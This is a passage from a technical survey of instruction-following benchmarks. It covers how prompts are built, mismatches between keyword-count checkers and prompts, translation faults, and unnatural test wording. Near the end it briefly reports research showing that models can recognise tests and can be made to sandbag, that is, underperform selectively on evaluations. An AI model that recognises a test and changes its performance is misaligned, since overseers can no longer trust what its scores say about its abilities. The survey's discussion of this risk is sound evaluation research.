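A program can also assemble prompts without a generator. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the MOSAIC test this way in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Each prompt combines a writing task, a product and a list of constraints in a fixed template that tells the model to write the text and meet every constraint. There are four tasks (a marketing email, a product review, an FAQ entry and an internal memo) and eight products, from wireless earbuds to a savings account.

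For each of the 32 pairs of task and product, the program draws 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21 and shuffles their order. This produced 765,472 prompts. Purpura and colleagues kept 4,000, sampled so that each constraint appears about equally often with each task, each product and each list length.

Some constraints have slots of their own. The program picks one of four tones and takes keywords from a list of five for each product. For the savings account, these are "security", "growth", "flexibility", "FDIC insured" and "no fees", any of which a bank's marketing department might well ask for. Purpura and colleagues wrote the lists themselves, without a corpus search or a generator. This works because there are only eight products, but it would be slow for a test that needs hundreds of themes in fourteen languages.

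Fixed parts make it possible to study one thing at a time. Purpura and colleagues found, for instance, that the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested followed constraints more reliably when they came early in the list, while the Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models did better with later ones. They also found that most models had trouble combining required keywords with a target for easy reading. If a generator had written each prompt afresh, differences in wording would have confounded both results.

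The weakness is that nobody checks whether the constraints are compatible. One MOSAIC constraint asks for a special marker at the beginning of the content, and another asks for the response in JSON. A marker before the JSON breaks the format, and a marker inside it isn't at the start of the response. Qwen3 8B tended to fail one constraint when it satisfied the other (a correlation of −0.53), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to satisfy both or fail both (0.63). The models may have interpreted the ambiguous rules differently. A person or a careful generator writing the prompt could have removed the ambiguity by saying where the marker should go.

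MOSAIC also uses a model to judge its constraints on meaning and business language, such as having a clear purpose, so only some of the constraints it tests are verifiable. But a program can assemble prompts just as easily from verifiable constraints alone, such as word counts.

*IFEval-Extended* (Kovalevskyi, 2024) applies parameters to IFEval itself and produces thousands of prompts from a single base template. For example, a hypothetical template with 50 topics, 30 keywords and five counts would give 7,500 prompts. Kovalevskyi aims to reduce overfitting, because a developer can't train a model on the exact test prompts if they don't exist until the test begins.

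The sentence stays the same, though, so a model trained on the base template will still recognize it. MOSAIC's frame and its 21 constraints are public, although Purpura and colleagues also present generating new prompts as a defence against leaked test data.

### When to fix the wording

Fixed wording is better when a test compares different constraints or different numbers. If the prompt for three uses of a word has "please mention" and the prompt for five has "you must include", a difference in scores could come from either the number or the phrase. Dong and colleagues varied word limits in steps of ten, and they could attribute the jumps in their results to the number only because they used fixed templates.

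A fixed template also reduces the work of checking. A native speaker can approve one sentence with a slot for the keyword, and a program can then reuse it in hundreds of items without changing its meaning. The word "exactly" would appear in all of those items or in none. With free generation, somebody has to read every prompt, which is a heavy burden in languages with few reviewers, where the generator may also be weaker.

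Some research needs the constraint in a known place in the prompt. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it follow instructions better. The method has to identify which words of the prompt contain the instruction. IFEval prompts often mix the constraint with the task, so GPT-4o-mini first rewrote them to put the two in separate sections. The IndicIFEval template, by contrast, calls for integrating the constraint with the task.

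Free generation is worth the effort when the aim is to find out how models handle requests in the many forms that people give them. *A Multi-Dimensional Constraint Framework for Evaluating and Improving Instruction Following* criticizes templated constraints for lacking the variety of real use. Its pipeline adds constraints to an instruction, checks them for conflicts and then rewrites the whole instruction. The framework also varies the form of the constraints. According to a survey of 36 tests by Dong and colleagues, it uses three forms: examples, lists and constraints incorporated into the text. This is a sensible compromise, because researchers can compare the forms without first deciding which is most realistic.

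A constraint can also come in a second message. Pyatkin and colleagues offer an optional version of IFBench in which the model first answers the user's request, and the next message adds a constraint that changes the request. A stock sentence stating the constraint sounds less odd there, because people often ask for changes after seeing a draft and the constraint doesn't have to seem part of the original request.

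For keyword counts, the generator could instead write only the request, and a program could add the constraint using one of a handful of sentences that native speakers have written and approved. The prompts would still vary in theme and task, and the number in the text would always match the number in the checker. The constraint would come at the end with no reason given, as it also does in the three keyword-frequency prompts that Jayakumar and colleagues show from their own generator.

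## Checking that the prompt and the checker agree

A clear prompt is still a broken test item if its checker applies a different rule. Suppose a generator writes, "Write a short notice for a gallery's opening party. Use the word 'art' three times." The checker might count the letters "art" inside "party", miss "Art" with a capital, or accept a fourth use. Because the tested model is given only the prompt, it can follow the instruction correctly and fail, or use the word the wrong number of times and pass.

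### Counting rules for a keyword

A model might answer the gallery prompt with "Art lovers, join our party on Friday. See new art from local artists and support the arts." The number of uses of "art" depends on the counting rule, and the verdict also depends on whether "three times" means exactly three or at least three.

| Counting rule | Words that count | Total | Exactly three | At least three |
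|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, capitals must match | art | 1 | fail | fail |
| Whole words, any capitals | Art, art | 2 | fail | fail |
| Whole words and their inflected forms, any capitals | Art, art, arts | 3 | pass | pass |
| The letters anywhere, capitals must match | party, art, artists, arts | 4 | fail | pass |
| The letters anywhere, any capitals | Art, party, art, artists, arts | 5 | fail | pass |

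Most readers would probably say the notice uses the word "art" twice, which misses the target. IFEval's public code for keyword frequency applies the rule in the last row, looking for the keyword's letters anywhere in the response and ignoring case. The notice passes when the stored values are "at least" and 3.

The checker that counts keywords includes matches inside longer words. In the Tang dynasty prompt, which requires "war" at least eight times, "warlord", "toward" and "reward" all add to the count. IFEval's checker for forbidden words matches only whole words, so "party" counts as a use of "art" but doesn't break a ban on "art".

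Matching a keyword's letters anywhere, even inside other words, can make the count too high but never too low. This makes an "at least" constraint easier to pass and a "less than" constraint easier to fail. The problem is worst for short keywords such as "art" and "war", which appear inside many other words.

Counting whole words is closer to how people read, but it needs a rule for punctuation. Google Research's unit tests include a list in which each item is an asterisk followed directly by the keyword, as in "*keyword". A program that split the text at spaces and compared each piece with the keyword would find no match, because the asterisk would still be attached.

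The checker can have the right word but the wrong count. If a prompt says "exactly three times" and the checker stores only "at least 3", without a second entry for "less than 4", a response that uses the word seven times passes. The opposite mistake is to store both entries for a prompt that just says "three times". A response with four uses then fails, even though three can reasonably be read as a minimum. A response with exactly three uses satisfies both readings, but the test shouldn't depend on a model producing one. The simplest fix is to put "exactly" in the prompt and store both entries.

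### Word forms and boundaries in Indian languages

Inflection affects keyword counts more in many Indian languages than in English. In Assamese, "of citizenship" is a single word, নাগৰিকত্বৰ, the keyword নাগৰিকত্ব plus one letter. A report on a citizenship law will naturally use both forms. A checker counts both if it matches the keyword's letters anywhere, but only the form without the ending if it matches whole words.

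Matching letters doesn't catch every inflected form, though. The Hindi word for "boy", लड़का, becomes लड़के in the plural. The final vowel changes, so a search for the first form doesn't find the second. A checker that accepts inflected forms needs either a list of them for each keyword or a program that reduces words to their stems. The prompt also has to make clear which forms count.

Jayakumar and colleagues changed how IFEval's checkers divide text. The English version counts words, sentences and paragraphs with NLTK, a standard text-processing toolkit. For IndicIFEval they added the Indic NLP Library, which has rules for Indian scripts. Hindi sentences traditionally end with an upright stroke rather than a full stop, so a program that looks for full stops could count a whole paragraph as one sentence.

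Splitting a text into words (tokenisation) doesn't settle whether two forms are the same word. The library can separate নাগৰিকত্বৰ ("of citizenship") from the words around it, but the checker still needs a rule for whether it counts as নাগৰিকত্ব ("citizenship"). Jayakumar and colleagues don't specify that rule in their paper. If their code kept IFEval's letter matching for keyword frequency, নাগৰিকত্বৰ counts as নাগৰিকত্ব.

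Copying IFEval's whole-word matching would also cause errors in Indian scripts, which write most vowels as signs attached to a consonant. Python's standard text-search module treats consonants as parts of words but treats these vowel signs like punctuation. It finds a word boundary wherever the two kinds of character meet, so it puts boundaries in the wrong places.

| Hindi keyword | Text in the response | What a whole-word search does |
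|---|---|---|
| नदी ("river"), which ends in a vowel sign | नदी followed by a space | finds no boundary after the word and misses it |
| घर ("house"), which ends in a consonant | घरों, an inflected form meaning "houses" | finds a boundary before the vowel sign and counts a match |

With this search, a response could use the word for "river" in every sentence and still pass a check that forbids it. Jayakumar and colleagues report that models are much better at avoiding keywords than at including them. If their checker for forbidden words kept IFEval's search, that could account for part of the difference. Splitting the text into words and comparing each one with the keyword would avoid the problem.

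Spelling varies too, so NVIDIA's *IFEval-Hi Evaluation Framework*, which adapts IFEval to Hindi, standardises the text of both the response and the stored values before comparing them. For example, it treats क़ and क as the same letter, because writers often leave out the dot, and removes a mark that shows a nasal vowel. It reports the resulting score alongside the ordinary strict one.

Standardising prevents some unfair failures, but it can merge different words. If the rule for क़ extends to other dotted letters, राज़ ("secret") becomes the same as राज ("reign"). A keyword count would then treat the two as one word, which is a smaller version of the "party" problem.

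NVIDIA also raised the maximum length of a response from 1,280 to 4,096 tokens, because Hindi text often needs more tokens than English for the same content. A low limit can make a response fail a keyword count just because the software cuts it off before later uses of the keyword.

### Checks that a short program can run

Some mismatches are cheap to find. For an item in the style of IndicIFEval-Ground, a program can run four checks before any person or model reads the prompt:

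1. Parse the generator's output as JSON and confirm that it has the two expected fields.
2. Compare the constraint that the generator returned with the one it received.
3. Search the prompt for the keyword and the number.
4. Run the checker on the seed text, which should pass.

The comparison in step 2 catches cases where the generator changed "2" to "3" or translated the keyword. It should standardise the characters first, because a computer can store the letter क़ either as one character or as क plus a separate dot, and a strict comparison treats the two as different even though they look identical.

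To find the number in a prompt, the program needs a list of digits and number words for each language. In the two Assamese prompts about citizenship, the constraint lines have 2 and 4, but the prompts have the Assamese digits ২ and ৪. The Odia prompt about the revenue board spells out "twice" instead of using the digit 2. A search for "2" or "4" would wrongly reject all three prompts.

A successful search also doesn't confirm that the prompt states the constraint correctly. "Write three sentences and use 'ferry' once" and "use 'ferry' no more than three times" both contain "three" and "ferry", but they set different rules for how often to use the word. The search is still good at finding prompts that have lost the constraint altogether.

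Running the checker on the seed text tests whether the program that mined the constraint and the program that scores responses count the same way. The earlier ferry passage would fail. It came with a count of three, but it contains "ferry" once and "ferries" once, so the correct count is one or two, depending on whether plurals count. This version would pass: "The morning ferry and the evening ferry will not run on Thursday while engineers repair the pier. The noon ferry will leave from the fishing harbour."

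A single passing result doesn't show that the checker agrees with the prompt, because a checker that approves everything would also approve the seed text. Running the checker on altered copies of the corrected passage can show which rule it applies.

| Change to the passage | Verdict if the rule is exactly three whole words | What the opposite verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one "ferry" with "boat" | fail | the checker accepts too few uses |
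| Add a sentence with a fourth "ferry" | fail | the checker treats three as a minimum |
| Add a sentence with "ferryman" | pass | the checker counts letters inside longer words |

These copies take almost no effort to make, and a few are probably enough for each language and type of constraint. But they test only the checker. It could handle every copy correctly and still disagree with the prompt, for example if the prompt requires "at least three" and the checker applies a different rule.

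Jayakumar and colleagues describe automatic checks of this kind for the translated half of their test. If a model translates the prompt and the stored keyword separately, it may choose a different word each time. They therefore translated each keyword first, inserted it into the English prompt, and then translated the whole prompt. They used a pattern search to check that the keyword was still there, and put it back by hand where it was missing.

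Some keywords had to stay untranslated. If a prompt calls for an answer in German and bans "Flughafen", the German word for airport, translating that word into Hindi would make the ban pointless. The team marked such prompts and restored the original keywords after translation.

The pattern search can confirm that the text and the stored value match, but both may be wrong. In a prompt about the activity, the translation rendered the keyword "cook" as the word for a chef, so the team changed the English to "cooking" and translated it again. Native speakers still corrected between 5 and 61 of the 200 keywords, depending on the language.

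### Giving a model the checker's code

Dong and colleagues needed a more thorough check for their nine variants of each IFEval prompt, because a model had rewritten the prompts and sometimes the stored values. For every item, they gave another model, GPT-5-mini, the prompt, the stored values and the checker's source code. From the code, the model can work out how the checker counts instead of guessing from a name such as "keywords:frequency". An item is valid only if it meets three conditions.

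| Condition | Meaning | Keyword item that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt reflects the values | the prompt explicitly states every requirement in the stored values | the values require "art" at least three times, but the prompt only asks for a notice about art |
| The format is compatible | the wording allows a response that the code can pass | the stored keyword includes quotation marks that don't belong to the word |
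| The prompt is consistent | nothing else in the prompt contradicts the constraint | the prompt requires "art" three times and also limits the response to two words |

The instructions tell the model to be harsh, to treat an item as invalid by default, and not to accept a demand in the prompt as equivalent if it is stricter or looser than the stored value. A prompt for "exactly three" uses should therefore fail if the only stored entry is "at least 3". The model writes out its reasoning and returns true or false.

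To test the check, Dong and colleagues had the model that writes the variants insert errors on purpose. They made 300 flawed cases with each of their three methods of changing prompts, and the check caught 898 of the 900. A high score was likely because they had repeatedly revised the check's instructions using these same cases. The check also caught 2,997 of a further 3,000 flawed cases, which is better evidence.

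With three misses in 3,000, the true miss rate for deliberate errors is probably below 0.3%. The rate for accidental errors could be higher, because a model told to break an item may do so in an obvious way, such as changing 400 words to 500 in the prompt but not in the values. It seems less likely to produce a subtle mistake, such as a prompt whose constraint has two reasonable readings.

The conditions also don't check whether a wrong response can pass, only whether a correct one can. In the gallery example, a response that uses the word "art" three times passes IFEval's code, so the item could meet all three conditions even though the code also counts the "art" in "party". A model that reads the code might notice this, but the instructions don't tell it to reject the item for that reason.

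#### What the 90% figure measures

Dong and colleagues also ran the check on IFEval's 541 original prompts and report "90.0% precision". Precision normally means the share of flagged cases that are flawed, which would mean that nine out of ten flagged cases were flawed. The paper doesn't define the term or give the number of flagged cases, and the figure could instead be the share of the original prompts that the check accepted.

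The second reading, that the check accepted 90% of the prompts, fits the context better. Accepting 487 of 541 prompts gives 90.0%, and Dong and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that the check rejects few valid prompts. They add in a footnote that many of the flagged prompts were in fact flawed or ambiguous. This footnote makes sense if the check flagged 10% of the prompts, but it would be odd if the figure already meant that 90% of the flagged prompts were flawed. On this reading, the check flagged 54 prompts, and it is unknown how many of them were valid.

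#### Why they accept false alarms

Dong and colleagues designed the check to catch as many flaws as possible, even if it also rejects good prompts. Rejected variants are easy to replace because the program keeps generating and checking new ones until it has enough, whereas a single impossible variant that gets through makes the whole ten-prompt item impossible.

Suppose that 10% of new variants are flawed. Without a check, the chance that an item has at least one flawed variant among its nine is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Now add a check that catches 99.9% of the flaws but also rejects 10% of the good variants. The flawed share of the variants that remain is

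(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012%.

That is less than one flawed variant among the 4,869 the test needs. The program would have to generate about 6,000 variants to get 4,869 accepted ones, but this low error rate is well worth a few thousand calls to a small model.

False alarms do further harm if they aren't random. A harsh check may reject unusual wording more often than plain wording, which would make the surviving prompts more alike and perhaps easier. It may also reject good prompts that ask for exact counts. The instructions are to treat every constraint independently, but "exactly three" has two entries, each looser than the prompt, so a model that followed the instructions literally could reject a good item.

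As further evidence that the variants are sound, Dong and colleagues point out that GPT-5 passed all ten prompts for 78.4% of the items. This shows that those prompts can be satisfied, but not that they match their checkers, because a prompt that asks for exactly three uses is easy to pass when its checker accepts three or more. Any impossible prompts would be among the other 21.6% of items, and the result doesn't show whether there are any.

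### Flawed items in IFEval itself

The same paper lists four classes of corrections to the original IFEval, based on manual review and problems that users reported.

| Flaw | Example | Correction | Prompts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't match the checker's code | a prompt asks for at least five sections, but the code accepts only exactly five | the prompt now says "exactly" | 37 |
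| The prompt contradicts the stored values | a prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the stored values are "less than" and 6 | the prompt now says "less than 6 times" | 5 |
| The prompt has a typo | a prompt asks for six asterisks as a separator but prints seven | the prompt now prints six | 1 |
| The constraints conflict | a prompt requires the model to repeat a request that contains a comma, and also bans commas | the ban is gone | 6 |

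The list has 49 prompts, or 9% of the test, but most of the faults are minor. In 29 cases, the prompt requires all capitals or all lowercase but omits the code's requirement that the answer be in English. Models nearly always answer English prompts in English, so this probably changed few scores. The other 20 prompts make up 3.7% of the test.

The contradictory values are worse because they reverse the result. A model that followed the original prompt and used the letter "o" eight times failed, while one that ignored the instruction and used it twice passed. Dong and colleagues changed the prompt to fit the stored values, so the item is now consistent but tests the opposite of the original instruction.

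They also had to fix the letter-frequency checker, which supported only the letters a to z and so couldn't score the prompt that asks for hashtags. They extended it to any character. NVIDIA removed a similar restriction for Hindi, where it would have ruled out the entire script.

Loose scoring can hide the flaw in the six prompts with conflicting constraints. These prompts require the response to repeat a request that contains a comma while avoiding commas. No response can do both under strict scoring, so even a perfect model could pass at most 535 of the 541 prompts, or 98.9%. Loose scoring can pass the six prompts by accident. If the model repeats the request on the first line and writes the rest without commas, the full text meets the repetition constraint and the version without its first line meets the comma ban. A gap between strict and loose scores on one prompt can therefore mean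 that the prompt is broken.

Zhou and colleagues missed these flaws despite their filtering and hand editing. A reviewer who reads only the prompt can spot a typo or a conflict between two constraints, but can't tell that the stored relation is "less than". The reviewer also needs to see the stored values and know what the code does with them.

### Model screening and expert review in LexInstructEval

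Ren and colleagues had less to check, because their prompts and their checker use the same machine-readable rules. But a templated sentence can still be awkward or ambiguous, and two well-formed rules can contradict each other.

They therefore reviewed the finished prompts in two stages. A large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, first filtered out prompts with awkward phrasing or obvious contradictions. Expert annotators then checked the remaining prompts for subtler contradictions and vague wording. They also made sure that each prompt stated everything the response had to do, so that a model couldn't fail for missing an unstated requirement. Ren and colleagues don't say how many prompts each stage removed, so it is hard to tell how much the expert review added.

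They also compared the checker's verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of 500 cases, and the verdicts matched 97% of the time. This comparison can find errors that Dong and colleagues' check may miss. If an expert counts two uses of "art" in the gallery notice and the program counts five, the difference reveals the program's counting rule.

The remaining 3% is about 15 cases. Errors at that rate matter little when two models are 20 points apart, but they could matter when the gap is one or two points and the errors affect one model more than the other. For example, a checker that counts letters inside longer words such as "party" favours a model that writes longer responses, because longer responses contain more of those words.

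## Unnatural prompts and how to detect them

A prompt can match its checker and still be something nobody would send to a chatbot. It may use language that no native speaker would write, set a constraint that no user would ask for, or be worded in a way that reveals it is a test. These faults can occur separately. For example, a prompt in flawless Hindi may require five unrelated keywords, while a clumsy translation may contain an ordinary request for a summary. They also need different fixes, because a native speaker can correct bad language but can't supply a good reason for an arbitrary word count.

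### Language that no native speaker would write

Machine translation is one source of this fault. Jayakumar and colleagues show four IFEval prompts that went wrong on the way into Hindi.

| English prompt | Hindi result | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Write a haiku about moms with the keywords "mom" and "mother" | both keywords became माँ | a single word meets both requirements |
| Translate a Chinese sentence into German without using "heute" ("today") | the Chinese sentence and the German word both became Hindi | the ban covers a Hindi word that a German answer wouldn't contain anyway |
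| End with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and put nothing after "with" | the closing phrase has no word for "with", but the rule still mentions one | the rule refers to a word that isn't there |
| Summarize a passage on quantum entanglement in fewer than four sentences | the request disappeared and only the passage remained | the tested model has no task |

Errors like these can raise or lower a score. A haiku about mothers will probably contain माँ even without an instruction to include it, so the first item becomes easier in Hindi than in English. The last item becomes much harder because the tested model never receives the request.

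Jayakumar and colleagues found merged keywords with a script that compared the English keywords in each prompt with their translations. When two keywords had been translated as the same word, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a synonym. When a prompt's request was lost in translation, they removed the line break or phrase that had caused the problem and put it back afterwards. They dropped a few prompts, such as the one about the word "with", because repairing them would have complicated the process.

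A developer who doesn't speak the language can't see most of these faults. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from 12 tests used for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They found no valid items in their sample of a machine-translated test called HellaSwag. In one machine-translated version of a science test, ARC, about 20% of items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In a better version, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. A test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland had no severely flawed items.

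The raters agreed poorly on some of the worst tests, although for HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the items were. The tests also consist mainly of questions rather than instructions with constraints. A model can sometimes work out what a badly translated question means, but it is less able to recover from a badly translated keyword, because the checker accepts only the stored form.

Hiring translators doesn't guarantee natural language either. The Belebele paper says that experts translated its reading test without machine translation. But Ingimundarson and colleagues found an Icelandic item in which the country Turkey was translated as "kalkúnn", the word for the bird, and they suspect that some translators used machine translation anyway.

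#### How much translation changes the score

The best-known estimate comes from *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which adapted IFEval to 30 languages. Five of them have both a machine-translated version and a localised one, which corrects the translation and replaces foreign references. For Indian readers, for example, a story about Thanksgiving becomes one about Diwali. Language models rewrote the cultural content, three models voted on the results, and people rechecked anything that a majority rejected.

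Zeng and colleagues estimate that machine translation understates accuracy by 7–22%, but their average results show a much smaller effect. The table gives prompt-level accuracy averaged over 25 models.

| Language | Localised | Machine-translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.29% | 48.77% | +2.52 |
| Yoruba | 22.13% | 19.77% | +2.36 |
| Chinese | 55.24% | 53.60% | +1.64 |
| Malay | 56.31% | 57.36% | −1.05 |
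| Spanish | 63.27% | 64.58% | −1.31 |

In Malay and Spanish, models did slightly better on the machine translations than on the localised prompts. Results for individual models varied more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher on the localised Yoruba prompts, but GPT-4o scored 5.1 points lower. The direction of the difference can also depend on the metric. In Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.6 points lower on the localised prompts at prompt level but 10.3 points higher at instruction level.

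The 7–22% range therefore describes some combinations of model, language and metric, and isn't suitable as a standard correction. It also doesn't isolate the effect of awkward language. Jayakumar and colleagues attribute the gap largely to English rules, such as those on capital letters, that stop making sense after translation, and a model can fail an impossible rule without having trouble with the phrasing.

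### Constraints that no user would ask for

The IFBench item in EvalScope's documentation requires a response about corruption to include "nebula" twice and four other unrelated keywords. The item is written in ordinary English, and better phrasing wouldn't make it less strange because the keyword requirement itself is odd.

Other constraints in the same test are ordinary. A user might well want seven rows of comma-separated data with named columns, or dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD. A user seems less likely to need a response made up entirely of words whose lengths are prime numbers. Pyatkin and colleagues include all of these among their 58 constraint types, so a single IFBench score combines realistic tasks with puzzles.

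In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied what users actually ask for, starting from a million conversations on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed coding tasks, toxic language and anything not in English. A Llama model judged whether each message set constraints, and they kept the 10% it was most certain about. GPT-4o split those messages into separate constraints, which gave 7,523 tasks with 24,731 different constraints, an average of 3.25 per task.

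Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types. Five have no close counterpart among IFEval's 25.

| What users constrain | Meaning | Closest types in IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | elements or ideas that must be in the response or stay out of it | required and forbidden words, postscript |
| Focus or emphasis | what the response should give most weight to | none |
| Style and tone | formality, mood and manner | none |
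| Persona and role | a character or kind of expert to imitate | none |
| Quality | coherence, accuracy or clarity | none |
| Editing | what to change or keep in an existing text | none |
| Format and structure | bullet points, tables or layout | bullet points, titles, sections, JSON |
| Length | limits on words or characters | numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs |

"Include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis" were the most common. Requiring a keyword is therefore closer to real use than the IFBench item suggests, but users mostly care about content. A job applicant might ask a model to mention five years in sales, and would accept "I have sold kitchens since 2021". A checker that looks for the keyword "sales" would reject that sentence.

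Real prompts aren't a perfect standard of natural behaviour. People visit Chatbot Arena partly to try models out, so some of their prompts are tests too. Lior and colleagues also noticed that some of the most constrained tasks were attempts to trick a model into saying something forbidden. Keeping only the messages that most clearly set constraints probably made the collection more demanding than everyday use.

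### The case for artificial constraints

Realistic constraints are harder to score. Lior and colleagues had to use a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether each response met each constraint, which brings back the uncertainty that IFEval's checkers were meant to remove. DeepSeek-V3 also ranked first among the 14 models tested. Three other judges ranked it first too on a sample of 500 tasks, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the result, but checking constraints with a program, such as one that counts words, avoids this concern.

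An artificial constraint also makes it clearer why a response passed. A report on a citizenship law will contain "citizenship" whether or not the prompt requires it, but an essay on corruption will almost never contain "nebula" twice by accident. If it does, the model almost certainly followed the instruction.

A researcher can measure how much habit contributes by running each prompt with and without its constraint. Let p₀ be the share of responses that pass the checker when the prompt doesn't mention the constraint, and p₁ the share that pass when it does. If the instruction never spoils a response that would have passed anyway, the share of failures that it corrects is

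(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Suppose 95% of responses avoid a certain word without being told to, and 98% avoid it when told to. The instruction corrects 3 of every 5 failures, or 60%. If no responses contain "nebula" twice without being told to, and 60% do when told to, the instruction also corrects 60% of failures, even though the raw scores of 98% and 60% are 38 points apart.

In IndicIFEval, models avoided keywords far more reliably than they included them. Jayakumar and colleagues take this as a sign that models can suppress an idea more easily than they can produce an exact word form. The same arithmetic could explain much of the difference, since most responses lack most words and a model that ignored a ban would often pass.

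Unfamiliar constraints can also reveal narrow training. In mid-2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. One version of the open model Tülu 3 met 79.3% of IFEval's keyword constraints but only 7.0% of IFBench's constraints on words. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. But they also chose IFBench's types to be difficult, so the gaps reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

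Their training experiments give some reason to test keyword control separately. Leaving the keyword or length constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores more than leaving out any other group they tried. Leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference. Models apparently don't learn to control keywords and length just from training on other constraints.

It is less clear that artificial constraints rank models misleadingly. Lior and colleagues compared the ranking from their real tasks with rankings from existing tests, including IFEval. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.82. But their models ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and almost any test would rank the largest above the smallest. The agreement was just as strong with MMLU, which tests knowledge. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about models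 of similar ability, where the choice of constraints would matter most.

A test can reasonably use both kinds of constraint if it reports them separately. "Kaleidoscope" is a fair measure of exact control over words, but it poorly estimates how often a model will satisfy its users, partly because a response can meet the constraint while ignoring the request.

### Wording that reveals a test

The IndicIFEval template bans words such as "test" and "evaluation", but a prompt can reveal its purpose without them. The IFEval haiku prompt uses the term "keywords", which few people would use when asking for a poem. It also requires the model to repeat the request first, and adds "do not say any words or characters before repeating the request". This addition prevents a stray introduction from interfering with the checker and has no other obvious use. A stock phrase such as "should appear 2 time(s)"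 is just as revealing, especially when hundreds of prompts share it.

#### Ranking real, templated and generated prompts

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), the closest study of this problem, compares three sources of prompts for measuring political bias in models. The real prompts came from public chat logs. The templated prompts had a slot for the topic, as in "What is your opinion on [X]?". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the generated prompts from detailed instructions and 20 real examples per topic. The topics were immigration, climate change, AI adoption, and three armed conflicts.

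Chalkidis assembled 120 sets, each with one prompt from each source. The prompts in a set shared a topic, a purpose (asking for information, exchanging opinions or getting help with writing) and a political stance. Three people and three language models ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person would be to type them into a chatbot. They saw the prompts in random order and could declare ties. A mean rank closer to 1 indicates more realistic prompts.

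| Source | Ranked first by people | Mean rank from people | Ranked first by models | Mean rank from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 39.2% | 1.25 | 39.5% | 1.71 |
| Templated | 24.7% | 1.53 | 15.5% | 2.26 |
| Generated | 36.1% | 1.26 | 45.0% | 1.56 |

People found the generated prompts about as realistic as the real ones. For writing help, the purpose most like an IFEval prompt, the generated prompts did slightly better, with a mean rank of 1.21 against 1.27 for the real ones.

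The models separated templated prompts more sharply than people did. Models ranked templated prompts first less often than prompts from the best source, by 29.5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 points for people. The mean ranks aren't comparable between the two groups, because people declared at least one tie in 83% of their rankings and models in only 24%, and ties pull every rank towards 1.

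The models also agreed with each other more than the people did. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was .65 among the models and .21 among the people. One human rater noticed the repeated phrases in the templated prompts but decided not to count them as unrealistic. People may therefore recognise a template more often than their rankings suggest.

The instructions could account for some of these results. The ranking guidelines listed survey-like and formulaic phrasing as signs of an artificial prompt, and many templates are phrased that way. The models received the same guidelines, without a final section that encouraged people to follow their instincts, and may have applied them more literally than people did. The guidelines also listed casual, informal writing as a sign of a real person, and Chalkidis had told the generator to write that way. This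 gave the generated prompts an advantage that they might lose with raters who had no such list.

The near-tie between real and generated prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with so many ties and so little agreement, three raters could easily miss a modest difference. All three raters work on AI-related topics. The prompts were all political and in English, and none was built to contain a verifiable constraint. The study supports using a generator to write the request, but it doesn't show that the request would still seem real after someone added "use the word 'citizenship' exactly four times".

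#### Natural prompts can be less clear

Chalkidis also checked whether readers could tell what each prompt was about. Two people and two models labelled 150 prompts, and Cohen's kappa measured how well their labels matched the intended ones. A kappa of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Source | Topic, people | Topic, models | Purpose, people | Purpose, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
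| Real | .99 | .96 | .49 | .64 |
| Templated | 1.00 | 1.00 | .60 | .73 |
| Generated | .92 | .76 | .82 | .82 |

The purpose of the generated prompts was their clearest feature, and the topic was the least clear. Some mentioned "the war" without saying which one, as people do when they assume everyone knows. The generator wrote these vague prompts even though it had been told to make the topic identifiable, and Chalkidis later had the same model repair them.

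Prompts with verifiable constraints could have a similar problem. "Mention the ferry a few times" sounds more natural than "use the word 'ferry' exactly three times", but no checker can score the vaguer version fairly. A generator with strong instructions to sound natural may replace an exact number with a vague one, so any rewrite for naturalness needs another check against the stored values.

#### Whether recognition changes the answers

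Chalkidis identifies two relevant studies from 2025. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham and colleagues found that leading models can distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that researchers can get a model to underperform selectively on tests, which is known as sandbagging.

These findings suggest that a model might recognise a test prompt and answer it differently, but they don't show that this happens with keyword counts. Chalkidis notes that research on the question has mostly used capability tests and general transcripts. The ranking study didn't examine it either, because its models judged prompts without answering them. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, since a test score would overstate a model's everyday reliability if the model took more care in tests and understate it if the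 model held back.

Chalkidis did find that the source of a prompt changes the answers. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 mini answered templated and generated prompts that were meant to be politically neutral. Three other models rated its answers from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. The average distance from neutral was 0.48 for templated prompts and 0.07 for generated ones. Chalkidis attributes this mainly to leading phrases in the templates, such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model seemed to treat as a judgment. That could explain the result even if the model didn't recognize that it was being tested.

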